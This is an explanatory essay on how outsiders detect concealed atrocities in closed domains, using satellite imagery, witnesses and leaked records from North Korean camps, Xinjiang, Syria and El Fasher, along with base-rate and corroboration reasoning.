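# Detecting hidden atrocities inside closed physical and digital domains

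## What it means to detect an atrocity from outside

A closed domain is a territory, facility or computer system whose controller decides who enters, who leaves and what information gets out. The controller may be a person, an organisation, a state or, so far only hypothetically, an AI system. Examples of closed domains include a North Korean prison camp, a military base in the Syrian desert and a private data centre. Closure comes in degrees, since guards go home, trucks use public roads, and satellites can photograph roofs.

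An atrocity is an act of extreme cruelty, such as mass killing, torture, enslavement or imprisonment in conditions that kill, and it usually has many victims. International lawyers generally use the word for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The everyday sense is wider and can include victims whom no treaty covers, even computer programs, if any program can suffer.

To detect an atrocity from outside is to establish, without the controller's cooperation, that one is happening or has happened. The evidence has to leave the domain somehow, and each route by which it can do so is a channel. There are four:

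- Physical traces are changes in the world that someone outside can measure, such as a new wall, a burial mound or waste heat.
- Records are the documents, photographs and databases that the controller's own staff produce, and that sometimes leak or fall into other hands.
- Witnesses are people who were inside, or close by, and who can now talk.
- Population statistics are counts of births, deaths and residents, from which a demographer can work out that people are missing.

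### Concealed, denied and ignored

People often say that the world "did not know" about an atrocity even when the facts were available at the time. Outsiders may lack the facts because the controller has hidden them, have facts that the controller disputes, or accept the facts and do nothing. Better detection helps a great deal with hidden abuse, somewhat with disputed abuse, and hardly at all when outsiders already accept the facts but do not act.

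A controller can hide an atrocity again after outsiders have found it, as happened in Syria. During the civil war, human rights activists exposed a large mass grave at Qutayfah, near Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's army later dug it up and trucked thousands of bodies to a second grave in the desert near Dhumair, more than an hour away, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Japan Times (2025). The trucks ran four nights a week for nearly two years, from 2019 to 2021, according to L'Orient Today, and Arab News' *Assad-era plot to hide thousands of Syria's dead* reports that those responsible kept the operation secret for six years. Anyone who followed the activists' evidence to Qutayfah after 2021 would have found an excavated site.

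The standard account of denial, sociologist Stanley Cohen's *States of Denial* (2001), separates literal denial (nothing happened) from interpretive denial, in which a government admits that something happened but gives it another name, such as "moderate physical pressure" for torture or "transfer of population" for forced expulsion. Cohen's example of long official denial is the killing of nearly one and a quarter million Armenians between 1915 and 1917. Official records, survivors and witnesses documented the killings thoroughly, and outside observers accepted the main details soon afterwards, but successive Turkish governments went on denying responsibility for eighty years. Cohen also allows that some denials are true. Innocent and guilty governments will both deny an accusation, so an outsider can learn very little from the denial alone.

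Cohen uses the term "implicatory denial" for when people know about abuse and ignore it, accepting the facts but not that anything follows from them. He saw this first-hand after he began working with the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem in 1990 on allegations that interrogators were torturing Palestinian detainees. Officials denied the findings, attacked the organisation, and said the methods were not torture and were justified anyway. Newspapers widely reproduced drawings of the methods. By Cohen's account, the silence then returned, although nearly everyone in the country had some personal link to army service and could have confirmed a good deal privately. He came to doubt that another report would change anything.

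Real cases can combine secrecy and denial. North Korea keeps investigators out of its political prison camps and also denies that the camps exist, so outsiders have to uncover the facts and then defend them against its denials.

Of all the parts of this problem, concealment matters most to writers on suffering risks, or s-risks. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define these as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. In one outcome they describe, only a fraction of a very large population lives in hellish conditions, so most inhabitants could be doing well and know nothing about it. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, imagine a sadistic dictator with advanced technology and permanent rule over the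 Earth, and nobody left to act as a restraint. They expect the most dangerous people of this kind to be good at hiding their personalities, which is different from hiding a camp. They call their specific scenarios speculative, and they rate the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risk factors, such as war and extremism, as fairly weak. Still, if a cruel controller had rivals or neighbours, they could act only on what they knew, so the controller's ability to hide its actions would affect whether anyone could deter or stop it.

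### Five questions

An outsider who suspects an atrocity has to find out whether a site exists, what it is for, how its controller treats the people there, how many people are affected, and who is responsible. The order matters because each answer depends on the ones before it. Evidence that answers one question may not answer the next.

The Ch'oma-bong valley in North Korea illustrates this. It lies about 70 km north-northeast of Pyongyang and borders Camp 14, a political prison camp (*kwanliso*). In January 2013 the blogger Curtis Melvin suggested publicly that the valley might hold a new camp. Amnesty International then examined satellite images of the valley from 2006 to February 2013 in *New Satellite Images Show Blurring of Political Prison Camp and Villages* (2013). In *North Korea Ch'oma-bong Restricted Area*, Bermudez, Dinville and Eley (2016) extended the analysis to May 2015 for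 the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea (HRNK), a US non-governmental organisation.

There is no serious doubt that the site exists. Both analyses describe a new perimeter about 20 km long, with guard posts and a controlled entrance. They disagree on the number of guard posts. Amnesty counted 20 probable posts by 2010, while Bermudez and colleagues counted seven along the outer fence and nine more around two inner compounds. Either count is enough to conclude that someone enclosed the valley and guards it.

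Its purpose is less certain. Amnesty International noticed that the probable guard towers stood near the populated part of the valley and the entrances rather than along the boundary with Camp 14, which suggested that they were there to confine or watch the people in the valley. Amnesty only raised the possibility that the miners were forced labourers, and asked for access. Bermudez and colleagues concluded that the valley had been a working political prison camp since about 2007. They relied on its resemblance to known camps and on the 3.1 km of fence that it shares with Camp 14. They also had newer evidence from the two inner compounds, with double fences and nine guard towers, which were built between October 2013 and April 2014, after Amnesty's last image.

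Bermudez and colleagues acknowledged that no escapee had identified the place and that neither the South Korean nor the US government had publicly called it a kwanliso. People had farmed and mined the valley since at least the 1960s, and the original residents had probably stayed on inside the new fence. Their conclusion looks more likely than not, but they inferred it from resemblance, which can mislead. Escapees describe Camp 25, elsewhere in North Korea, as a political prison camp, but HRNK (2013) noted that from above it looks more like one of the country's ordinary long-term penitentiaries. An analyst with only the images would probably have misclassified it.

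Inferences of this kind depend on ground truth, which is direct knowledge of what happens at a few sites, used to interpret indirect evidence about others. The images of Ch'oma-bong show almost nothing about how guards treat prisoners, so an outsider has to infer this from what is known about other camps. A United Nations commission of inquiry found in 2014 that inmates of the kwanliso faced deliberate starvation, forced labour, executions and torture. Former prisoners of Camp 15, at Yodok, gave Amnesty International similar accounts, and everyone it interviewed had witnessed public executions. This is strong evidence about Camp 15, but it applies to Ch'oma-bong only if Ch'oma-bong is the same kind of place, so any doubt about the site's purpose is also a doubt about how prisoners are treated there.

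Estimating how many people live in a place is harder still. Amnesty thought the new buildings could mean that the valley's population had grown by 750 to 1,500 people. Bermudez and colleagues counted about 54 new housing units and agreed that the population had grown, but judged an accurate estimate impractical with such limited information. The purpose of Camp 25 is clearer, but HRNK's *North Korea's Political Prison Camp, Kwan-li-so No. 25* still gives a range of 2,500 to 5,000 prisoners. HRNK had 20 high-resolution images of the forced labour camp at Pokchong-ni, near Pyongyang, but offered no figure, in part because North Korean officials are skilled at camouflage and deception.

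Establishing responsibility for an atrocity requires evidence of who ordered it, which images cannot show. HRNK's *Switchback*, which examines whether prisoners from Camp 16 worked at the Punggye-ri nuclear test site, concludes that commercial satellite images can reveal large-scale activity on the ground, "not motivation or political directives". The Syrian investigators could name the man who oversaw what Syrian officers called "Operation Move Earth" because they had documents written by those officers and accounts of the journeys from drivers, soldiers, mechanics and diggers. The new Syrian government then ordered soldiers to guard the Dhumair grave and opened a criminal investigation, L'Orient Today reported.

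Leaked files from Assad's security services, known as the Damascus Dossier, gave some families their first proof that a missing relative was dead, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Such a record can confirm that a named person died without showing where the body is or how many others died in the same place.

### Base rates

Analysts had a reason to look at Ch'oma-bong because it borders a known camp. A search of a whole region, such as the search for detention camps in Xinjiang in western China, starts with a long list of places that are nearly all harmless. The base rate is the share of candidates, before any testing, that are what the searcher is looking for. When the base rate is low, even a good test produces mostly false alarms.

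As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has 50,000 walled compounds that might be camps, and 400 of them are (a base rate of 0.8%). An analyst's checklist of features visible from above flags 95% of camps and 2% of other compounds. It therefore flags 380 of the 400 camps and 992 of the 49,600 harmless compounds, so only 28% of the 1,372 flagged compounds are camps. Although the checklist misclassifies only about 2% of all compounds, most of those it flags are factories, schools and warehouses.

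Now suppose a second analyst examines the 1,372 flagged compounds with a different test, which has the same error rates but makes its errors independently of the first. The second test flags 361 of the 380 camps and only about 20 of the 992 harmless compounds.

| | Before any test | Flagged once | Flagged twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camps | 400 | 380 | 361 |
| Other compounds | 49,600 | 992 | about 20 |
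| Share that are camps | 0.8% | 28% | about 95% |

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Each flag multiplies the odds that a compound is a camp by 47.5, which is 95% divided by 2%. The odds start at 1 to 124, rise to about 0.4 to 1 after one flag, and reach about 18 to 1 after a second. Requiring both flags gives more certainty but also more false negatives, because the first test misses 20 real camps and the second misses another 19.

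In a real closed domain, nobody knows the base rate, and the chance that a flag is right depends heavily on it. If the country had 40 camps instead of 400, a single flag would be right less than 4% of the time, and a double flag about 64% of the time. This is also why a tip or a suspicious location helps so much. Even before any flag, a valley that shares a fence with a known camp is far more likely to hold a camp than a compound picked from a national list.

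### Corroboration

The rise from 28% to 95% depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. Suppose half of the 992 harmless compounds are guarded mines, which both tests always flag by mistake. The second test then flags all 496 mines and about 10 of the other harmless compounds, and the share of double flags that are right falls to about 42%. If the second analyst repeats the first one's checklist, the share stays at 28%, even though two analysts agree.

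Two pieces of evidence corroborate each other only if they agree and their errors have different causes. Two newspapers that interview the same escapee do not corroborate each other. The two studies of Ch'oma-bong do so only partly, because both relied on images from the same company, DigitalGlobe. Their agreement helps rule out a careless measurement of the fence, but does much less to rule out a shared mistake about what the fence is for.

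The evidence on the Dhumair grave is better in this respect. Reuters spoke to 13 people with direct knowledge of the operation, any of whom might have misremembered or had a motive to shift blame. It also studied more than 500 satellite images of the two sites, taken over more than a decade. Forensic geologists then advised the reporters on drone photographs that showed colour changes in the disturbed soil around the trenches. The trucks had carried earth along with the bodies, and the natural soil at Dhumair is greyer than that earth. The James Hutton Institute's *How the Hutton's Centre for Forensic Soil Science contributed to the identification* reports that this analysis supported the reporters' findings. The soil evidence was not a separate discovery, because the witnesses had led the reporters to the site, but it is independent in the way that matters here because the soil's colour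 does not depend on what the witnesses remembered.

Independence can also break down in the other direction, when a controller makes several channels fail at once. Bermudez and colleagues warn that North Korean officials understand camouflage and deception and have probably used both at Ch'oma-bong. A state that disguises its buildings can also stop its prisoners from escaping. If satellite images of some other valley show nothing suspicious and no witness has ever come out of it, both facts may have the same cause. An outsider who counts them as two separate reasons for reassurance makes the same mistake as the analyst who repeated the checklist.

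## What satellite images can and cannot show

A controller can turn visitors away but cannot hide a whole valley from above. Satellite images are therefore the first physical traces that outsiders collect from many closed domains, and sometimes the only ones. As at Ch'oma-bong, the images show that a site exists much more clearly than they show what happens inside it.

### What an analyst sees

The detail in an image depends on its ground sample distance, which is the distance on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels. HRNK calls an image high-resolution if this distance is less than a metre, and the best commercial satellites reach about 30 cm. At 30 cm, a car is about 15 pixels long and a three-metre-wide guard tower is ten pixels wide. A person standing is a dot of one or two pixels with a shadow, and a person lying down is four to seven pixels long. The European Space Agency's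 free Sentinel-2 images have pixels 10 metres wide, so a large building appears as a small block and a guard tower can't be seen.

High-resolution satellite images show shape more precisely than colour. Most are "pan-sharpened", meaning that the supplier has combined a sharp black-and-white picture with a colour picture about four times coarser. An analyst can therefore trust the outline of an object more than the exact colour of a small patch of ground.

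Few features identify a prison on their own, since factories also have high walls and army bases also have guard posts. Analysts look at how the features fit together, and above all at what the guards are placed to watch. At Camp 25, the North Korean camp that looks from above like an ordinary penitentiary, 12 guard positions overlook a walled compound in the south-eastern corner. The compound covers 690 square metres and contains a single one-storey building. North Korea does not store heavy equipment or munitions in buildings of that size and construction, so HRNK concluded that the compound most likely holds especially important prisoners. Because this reasoning works by elimination, its reliability depends on how well the analysts know what else North Korea builds.

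Comparing images from different dates can reveal signs of activity and change at a camp. At Camp 25, piles of sawdust change size and shape, which suggests that the wood workshop is running, and crops appear and disappear in the fields. New fences suggest tighter control, and a car park where there used to be barbed wire suggests that a camp has closed.

Each satellite image captures a fraction of a second and shows only what is outdoors, in daylight and not hidden by cloud. Events indoors or at night can be detected only if they change the ground, which torture in a cell does not. The Syrian army moved bodies to Dhumair at night, but the trenches there remained visible by day.

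### Searching Xinjiang

The Chinese government has detained Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities on a large scale in Xinjiang, a region nearly four times the size of California. In 2018, work by the anthropologist Adrian Zenz suggested that the region had around 1,200 camps, but outsiders had located only a few dozen. Police followed and often detained the reporters who went there.

For *Tracking China's Muslim Gulag* (2018), Reuters and Earthrise Media, a non-profit that analyses satellite images, started with public documents, such as construction tenders, and then followed 39 of the camps building by building. The built-up area of those camps almost tripled between April 2017 and August 2018. Starting from tenders largely avoids the base-rate problem, because officials have already described what they want built, but it cannot find a camp for which no tender appeared online.

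A team working for BuzzFeed News tried to search the whole region instead. The search began when Alison Killing, an architect on the team, read that the Chinese company Baidu painted chimneys and factories out of its street-level photographs and wondered whether it hid camps too. Killing recounts in *Interrogating China's "Google Maps" to Investigate the Xinjiang Detention Centers* that she looked up camps that journalists had already visited and photographed. Baidu had no street-level pictures near them. But when she zoomed in on its satellite map, a blank, light grey tile appeared over a camp and vanished when she zoomed in further.

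BuzzFeed News' *Blanked-Out Spots on China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* (2020) reports that the team ruled out a loading error as the cause of the blank tiles on Baidu's maps, because Baidu's usual tile for a missing image is darker and carries a watermark. The team then checked six known camps and found blank tiles over five of them.

A visitor said in 2019 that the sixth camp was closed, which might explain why Baidu had not hidden it. But the team later noticed that Baidu did not use blank tiles in city centres at all. If that was the reason, a search for blank tiles would miss any camp in the middle of a city. Six camps are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Even if they had been a random sample, which they were not, finding five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to more than 99%.

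False positives were a bigger problem. Killing had expected a few hundred thousand blank tiles, but there were just over 5 million. Baidu had hidden military bases, power plants, mines, solar farms and some ordinary factories. Very few sensitive places are camps, and a blank tile showed only that somebody considered a place sensitive.

The team narrowed the list of places by considering what a camp needs. Builders have to bring in heavy machinery and concrete, guards want to live near schools and doctors, and connecting a site to existing power and water costs much less than laying new lines across a desert. So the team kept only the roughly 50,000 places near towns and major roads. This was sensible in Xinjiang, where even the huge and fairly remote camp at Dabancheng is beside a main road. The same filter would work badly in North Korea, where the state has put several of its largest camps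 in mountain valleys.

Killing checked the first 10,000 places in a week, so she can have spent at most about half a minute on each. She compared them with the known camps, using a list of features such as high perimeter walls, guard towers and barbed-wire pens in the courtyards. She also had photographs taken on the ground at several of the known camps, which the team used as its ground truth. The photographs let her confirm that what looked like a guard tower from above was one.

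The team also learned from the first 10,000 places where to look next. Nearly every county had an older detention centre in the middle of town and a newer, larger compound on the outskirts, often on an industrial estate. When a county seemed to have no camp, the team kept searching, and sometimes the available images were too old to show one. The most recent public high-resolution image of Yiwu, in eastern Xinjiang, dated from 2006. Planet Labs, a US satellite company, photographed such places again, and its 2020 image of Yiwu showed a complete new prison.

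The team finally listed 428 locations with the features of prisons or detention centres, and graded them:

| BuzzFeed News' judgement | Locations |
|---|---|
| In use: new camp or prison complexes | 268 |
| In use: older pretrial detention centres | 47 |
| Probably closed | 39 |
| Closed | 11 |
| Prisons from before the current programme | 63 |
| Total | 428 |

The 39 locations that are probably closed are different from the 39 that Reuters followed. The team excluded another 14 locations that other researchers had identified, because the satellite evidence for them was weak. It also reported whether a witness or another researcher supported each identification.

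There were less than 1% as many locations (428) as candidates (50,000), so the base rate was about as low as in the previous section's hypothetical country. The number of mistakes among the 428 is unknown, because nobody on the team could visit a sample of them and Killing thought it too dangerous to send a local journalist. The known camps were mostly converted schools and hospitals with barbed-wire fencing, while the newer compounds had thick concrete walls and looked more like other Chinese prisons. The features on Killing's list are good evidence that people are confined in a compound, but weaker evidence that they are held under the internment programme rather than after an ordinary criminal trial. To distinguish the two, the team relied partly on when each compound was built or extended.

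The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published its own survey in September 2020 and counted about 380 suspected detention sites that had appeared or grown since 2017. The totals are similar, but the two surveys only partly corroborate each other because both groups looked for the same kind of feature in the same kind of image, and BuzzFeed News thanks ASPI's Nathan Ruser for advice early in its project.

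### Camps or training centres

The Chinese government at first denied that the camps existed. In late 2018 it began calling them centres for education and vocational training, moving from what Cohen calls literal denial to interpretive denial. When BuzzFeed News sent a list of coordinates to the Chinese consulate in New York, the consulate replied that the centres teach job skills and respect for the law to people affected by extremism. It called the claim that a million Uyghurs had been detained a "groundless lie".

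A vocational college could easily have the walls, gates, dormitories and workshops seen at the sites, but it would have little use for their guard towers, or for wire pens that stop people from crossing a courtyard. The towers and pens are strong evidence that the people inside cannot leave. They don't show whether anyone teaches them a trade, since a prison can hold classes. The consulate itself compared the centres to compulsory programmes for terrorist criminals in other countries, which comes close to conceding that people are confined there.

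Images can also test claims about timing. In December 2019 the governor of Xinjiang, Shohrat Zakir, said that all the trainees had "graduated". ASPI found new construction at 61 sites between July 2019 and July 2020, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. But both surveys also found sites where the authorities had taken down fences and towers. BuzzFeed News found that in several cases a larger, more secure compound had opened nearby at about the same time, so the authorities may have moved the detainees.

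Satellite images cannot show why a particular person is held, how long they are held, or what the guards do to them. Evidence on those questions comes from former detainees and leaked documents, including the Xinjiang Police Files.

### A camp with escapees and a camp without

Comparing two North Korean prison camps gives a rough test of how much satellite images can show without witness testimony. People who have been inside Camp 25 have described it to researchers, but outsiders know of no one who has escaped from Camp 16.

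HRNK estimates that Camp 25 can hold 2,500 to 5,000 prisoners, based on the size of the prison and the number of beds that could fit inside. This is an estimate of capacity, and HRNK warns that the true number of prisoners could be near the top of that range because the authorities would not hesitate to overcrowd the prison. After studying images from 11 years, HRNK could neither confirm nor rule out escapees' figure of about 5,000.

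Images are more useful for ruling out extreme claims. A 2021 report put the population of Camp 25 at 41,000, which HRNK considers exaggerated. The site covers 0.98 square kilometres, so 41,000 prisoners would have about 24 square metres each, including every workshop, yard and road. Images sometimes show prisoners directly. *North Korea's Political Prison Camp Kwan-li-so No. 25, Update 4* (Bermudez, Scarlatoiu and Ha, 2024) includes one of prisoners working in the fields. But the number of people outdoors at one moment is a poor guide to how many live in the camp.

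Camp 16 is the largest kwanliso. HRNK's *North Korea Imagery Analysis of Camp 16* concludes from images that the camp is operating and in good repair, and that its main activities are logging and farming, with some mining, light industry and hydroelectric power. Over the period HRNK studied, the authorities tightened security and expanded the camp's economic activity. HRNK thinks the number of prisoners has grown significantly, and that some may work at the nearby Punggye-ri nuclear test site.

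The satellite images of Camp 16 give a fairly detailed picture of its economy but show almost nothing about its prisoners. HRNK recommends more monitoring to find better evidence of how many prisoners there are and to "identify possible human rights abuses". As at Ch'oma-bong, outsiders have to use what they know of other camps to infer how guards treat the prisoners. No former prisoner has come out to say whether Camp 16's appearance is as misleading as Camp 25's.

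North Korea announced in 2006 the closure of Camp 18, which lies across the Taedong River from Camp 14. Bermudez, Scarlatoiu and Ha (2024), in *North Korea's Political Prison Camp, Kwan-li-so No. 18*, used images from as late as January 2024 and found that significant parts of the camp had kept running until about 2012 or 2013. The authorities then demolished large sections but built new walled facilities and guard barracks in remote mountain areas inside the old boundary. This is good evidence against a complete closure, but the images don't show how many prisoners remain, and the analysts gave no population estimate. Some released prisoners reportedly chose to stay in the area, and the analysts could not tell from above which villages held prisoners and which held civilians.

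The building work has since spread well beyond the kwanliso. NK News' *North Korea continues prison expansion as satellite imagery reveals 3 more sites* (2026) reports major demolition and reconstruction at three more prisons, bringing the total since 2023 to 13. NK News interprets this as an effort to expand the state's capacity to imprison people. That is reasonable, but a larger prison could also hold the same number of prisoners in less crowded buildings, or house prisoners moved from elsewhere. The construction shows that the state is willing to spend money on prisons, but finding out how many prisoners they hold requires another source.

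### El Fasher

Analysts can examine a camp repeatedly because it stands for years, but a massacre may last three days. On 26 October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, after a siege of about 18 months. An earth wall surrounded the city, and most communications with the city failed. The Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health, which had been monitoring the area since 2023, published its first findings the day after the city fell.

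In its fuller study, from December 2025, the lab searched images from 26 October to 1 November for new groups of objects, then watched every site until 28 November, according to Dabanga's *Yale lab 'confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher'*. The lab found at least 150 clusters consistent with human remains.

They had several reasons for this interpretation. The objects had appeared during the attack. They were the right size, 1.3 to 2.0 metres long, a criterion that Savage Minds' *El Fasher One Year Later* quotes from the lab's first report. JURIST's *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan's El-Fasher* explains that many also lay close to reddish ground that later turned brown, as blood does. The lab recorded 38 such patches, 33 of them directly linked to clusters.

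The month of monitoring helped distinguish bodies from rubbish, because people do not usually come back to burn or bury debris. Within four weeks, 57 of the 150 clusters had vanished, 20 sites showed burning, and eight large patches of disturbed earth had appeared, seven of them in the Daraja Oula neighbourhood, according to Sudan Tribune's *Satellite images show 150 sites consistent with mass graves* (2025). The neighbourhood was the last place where civilians had taken refuge, and it also had the most clusters, 52. The lab could not use this test on clusters that stayed where they were, so it had to rely on size, timing and colour.

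RSF fighters themselves posted a video of the execution of ten detainees at the earth wall north of the city on 31 October. The researchers worked out where it was filmed and, in a satellite image from the same day, found a pile of bodies in the same place and lying in the same direction. Ground video and satellite images are prone to different errors, so the match is corroboration, at least for that site.

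The study is much weaker on numbers. The lab estimated that the RSF had killed people and disposed of objects consistent with human remains that were "likely in the tens of thousands", but it also wrote that its evidence could not be used to estimate how many had died. These statements are hard to reconcile. Even 20,000 objects would mean an average of 133 per cluster, and bodies in a pile hide one another, so analysts can hardly have counted them individually. The size of a grave does not reveal how many bodies it holds either, because those who fill it often stack them in layers, as the lab explained in an earlier report quoted in TRT World's *New satellite images suggest 'mass graves' in Sudan's Al Fasher*. The New Arab's *RSF destroying evidence of atrocities in Sudan* nevertheless presented the lab's estimate as a death toll.

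### Burials that stopped

Some of the lab's most interesting evidence is what the images did not show. About 90 burial mounds appeared in the Daraja Oula cemetery in the weeks before the RSF took the city, but no new ones appeared between 26 October and 28 November, during and after a massacre.

A missing trace is evidence against an innocent explanation if that explanation would probably have produced the trace and the satellite would have seen it. Both conditions hold here, because people who live in a city die and their relatives bury them, and satellites had already photographed dozens of fresh mounds in the same cemetery. Suppose, very cautiously, that normal life would have produced an average of only five burials in that month. If deaths occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. If the residents were dead, gone or confined, we would expect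 no new graves. Their absence therefore multiplies the odds against normal life by nearly 150, about three times as much as a flag from the checklist in the previous section's example.

The halt in burials at one cemetery shows that ordinary life did not continue under the new rulers, but it does not show what happened to the residents. They might have been killed, have fled, or have been too frightened to hold funerals. Burials also did not stop everywhere at the same time. Sudan Tribune's *RSF continues body disposal operations in Sudan's El-Fasher* (2025) describes about five new mounds at another cemetery, Al Rahma, in images from 25 October to 1 November.

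The lab chose between these possibilities by comparing El Fasher with Zamzam, a camp for displaced people south of the city. Satellites recorded large numbers of people leaving Zamzam when the RSF captured it in April 2025, but no comparable movement in the first days after El Fasher fell. The lab concluded that most civilians were probably dead, captured or in hiding, Middle East Eye reported.

This inference was less secure than the one about burials. The International Organization for Migration later reported that 106,000 people had been displaced from El Fasher after 26 October. Some may have left after the lab's early images, and people who walk at night or in small groups are difficult to see from space. Finding no refugees in a handful of images is weaker evidence than finding no graves over a month, because a family on a road may be gone within the hour, while a mound stays in place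 for weeks and can be seen in the next clear image.

Both inferences depended on knowing what normal life in the area looked like, which the lab had learned by watching it for two years. An analyst looking at an apparently empty valley in North Korea seldom has such a baseline.

### What people from the city reported

Witnesses began to confirm the main findings within weeks. The UN Human Rights Office interviewed more than 140 victims and witnesses in late 2025 and documented over 6,000 killings in the first three days of the attack, 4,400 of them inside the city. AP's *At Least 6,000 Killed over 3 Days during RSF Attack* (2026) reports that the office found these accounts consistent with satellite images and video, and considered the true toll "undoubtedly significantly higher". The office interviewed people in eastern Chad and in Sudan's Northern state, according to allAfrica's *Sudan*,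 so the accounts come from people who escaped.

The Standard's *UN Sudan probe finds 'hallmarks of genocide' in El-Fasher* (2026) reports that a separate UN fact-finding mission interviewed 320 people, verified 25 videos, and concluded in February 2026 that the attack bore the hallmarks of genocide. At the mission's press conference, in UN Geneva's *HRC*, its members said that videos and satellite images supported witness accounts at several places, including El Fasher University and the former Children's Hospital. The Yale lab had found five clusters at the university and two at the hospital. The UN's satellite evidence adds little independent support to the lab's findings, since both may have used the same images, but the witness accounts add a great deal. One survivor told the French broadcaster RFI that fighters had forced him to dig some of the mass graves, according to Benin Web TV's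 *Soudan : Un rescapé d'El-Fasher obligé de creuser des fosses communes*.

The RSF has repeatedly denied targeting civilians. Its commander, Mohammed Hamdan Dagalo, has acknowledged abuses by his fighters but disputes their scale, which is the hardest thing to establish from satellite images. The lab's director, Raymond (2026), told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Testimony* that as many as 60,000 people may have been killed in October and November. He was writing in a personal capacity, and the figure combines the clusters with reports from people on the ground, UN figures and Sudanese journalism, so it is not a measurement from satellite images alone. He expects months of burning and burial to make a full count impossible.

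A year later the city was still largely empty. allAfrica's *Yale Report Reveals El Fasher's Devastation a Year After RSF Takeover* (2026) describes how the lab measured this with plants. Leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so researchers can track vegetation with an index:

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

People, animals and vehicles normally keep plants down. Between January and March 2026, vegetation in the city was 9% above its average for the same months in 2019 to 2023. A wet year could also cause such an increase. The differences between neighbourhoods are stronger evidence, because nearby districts get roughly the same rain. Vegetation rose by 13.4% in the south-east of the city but by only 2.7% in Daraja Oula, where the RSF and most of the remaining residents live. In images from September 2026, eight of the nine main markets showed no activity.

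Here too, a resident has since seen the damage from the ground. The resident found the city destroyed and mostly abandoned, and told Human Rights Watch it was "as if a tsunami had hit" (*Sudan*, 2026).

### Photographs that nobody interpreted

Everything so far assumes that someone is looking at the images and knows what to look for. From April 1944, Allied reconnaissance aircraft repeatedly photographed the IG Farben synthetic oil and rubber plant near Auschwitz, in occupied Poland, so that bombers could attack it. Their cameras also captured the concentration and extermination camps a few kilometres away. The interpreters were looking for factories and bomb damage and did not recognise the camps, and the film went into an archive.

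In the late 1970s, two CIA photo interpreters, Dino Brugioni and Robert Poirier, re-examined wartime aerial photographs of Birkenau. In *The Holocaust Revisited* (1979), they identified the camp's gas chambers and crematoria, trains on the railway spur, and, in photographs from 25 August 1944, a line of people on their way to a crematorium.

Brugioni and Poirier had better equipment than the wartime interpreters, but it mattered more that survivors and postwar trials had already established which building was which. In 1944, very few of the industrial-looking sites in Poland were extermination camps, and nobody had a set of known examples to compare them with. But by that summer, Allied governments were receiving the substance of a report by two escapees describing the layout of Auschwitz and its killing installations. Anyone who had compared that report with the photographs could probably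 have matched them.

The Yale lab interpreted its images in time. By Raymond's account, it warned members of the UN Security Council in July 2023 that an attack on El Fasher was likely, issued nearly 70 reports during the siege, and briefed British officials more than two dozen times. The failure with the Auschwitz photographs was at least partly one of detection, but the massacre at El Fasher happened more than two years after the lab had detected the danger.

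### Who controls the images

Outside analysts seldom own satellites, so they depend on whoever does. BuzzFeed News was able to fill the gaps in its map because Planet Labs gave it high-resolution images and photographed locations at its request. Few companies can provide such images. The DigitalGlobe images of Ch'oma-bong, the Maxar images of Camp 25 and the Vantor images of El Fasher all come from essentially the same business, which has changed its name over time.

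Governments can restrict what these companies sell. US law allows the government to limit a licensed company's operations for national security or foreign policy reasons, and a 1997 amendment has long kept US companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those available from companies elsewhere. The US government is also one of the industry's largest customers, and can cut off people who use its subscription. In March 2025, during a dispute over peace talks with Russia, it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images on a US government portal. It restored access later that month. Maxar, which supplied many of the images, said the government had made the decision.

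Monitoring groups also depend on their funders. The US State Department funded the Yale lab's work on Sudan when it began in 2023. Raymond testified that the lab turned down further funding in January 2024 so that it could warn about El Fasher independently, and private donors have paid for the work since.

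## Records that leak or are captured

The controller's staff know why people are in a camp and what the guards do there, and they write much of it down. When their files leak or are captured, outsiders can learn names, dates and orders that satellite images can't show.

### Why abusive institutions write things down

Large camps are hard to run without written records, partly because superiors want to know how many people are held there. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022), the main study of a large collection of hacked police documents, describes a camp in Konasheher County, in south-western Xinjiang. Weekly security reports for the camp in September 2018 listed 4,528 detainees and 331 police staff. The camp's files also mention six detainees in solitary confinement and 446 recruited as informants.

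Staff also need orders, and officials need proof that they followed them. The Xinjiang authorities let nursing mothers stay out of the camps for up to a year. When one township committee took up a mother's case eight days after her year ended, an outside inspection team put the delay on a written list of the county's failings. Officials who keep careful records can answer such complaints.

Disciplinary files can unintentionally reveal how a camp is run. In 2018 a 23-year-old guard ordered a chicken dish to his watchtower and switched off the surveillance system so that it would not record the delivery. This set off an alert at the prefecture's command centre, and his superiors confined him for three days. The file shows that officials outside the camp controlled its cameras.

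Officials may also create records to hide what they did. In Syria, doctors at two military hospitals signed death certificates for prisoners who had died under torture. ICIJ found that the certificates almost uniformly gave the cause of death as "cardiorespiratory arrest", which occurs in nearly every death. Meanwhile, military photographers took pictures that showed the prisoners' injuries.

### Four ways out

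Secret files can get out when an insider leaks them, an outsider hacks into the computers that hold them, a member of staff defects with copies, or a regime collapses. An insider leaked the China Cables (a camp manual and four bulletins from Xinjiang), and a hacker copied the Xinjiang Police Files. A Syrian military photographer known as Caesar defected with pictures of dead detainees. The Damascus Dossier, a larger set of Syrian security files, came out after Assad fell.

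| Route | Collection | Newest records | Made public | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | China Cables | November 2017 | November 2019 | 2 years |
| Hack | Xinjiang Police Files | End of 2018 | May 2022 | About 3½ years |
| Defector's copy | Caesar photographs | August 2013 | January 2014 | 5 months |
| Fall of the regime | Damascus Dossier | December 2024 | December 2025 | 1 year |

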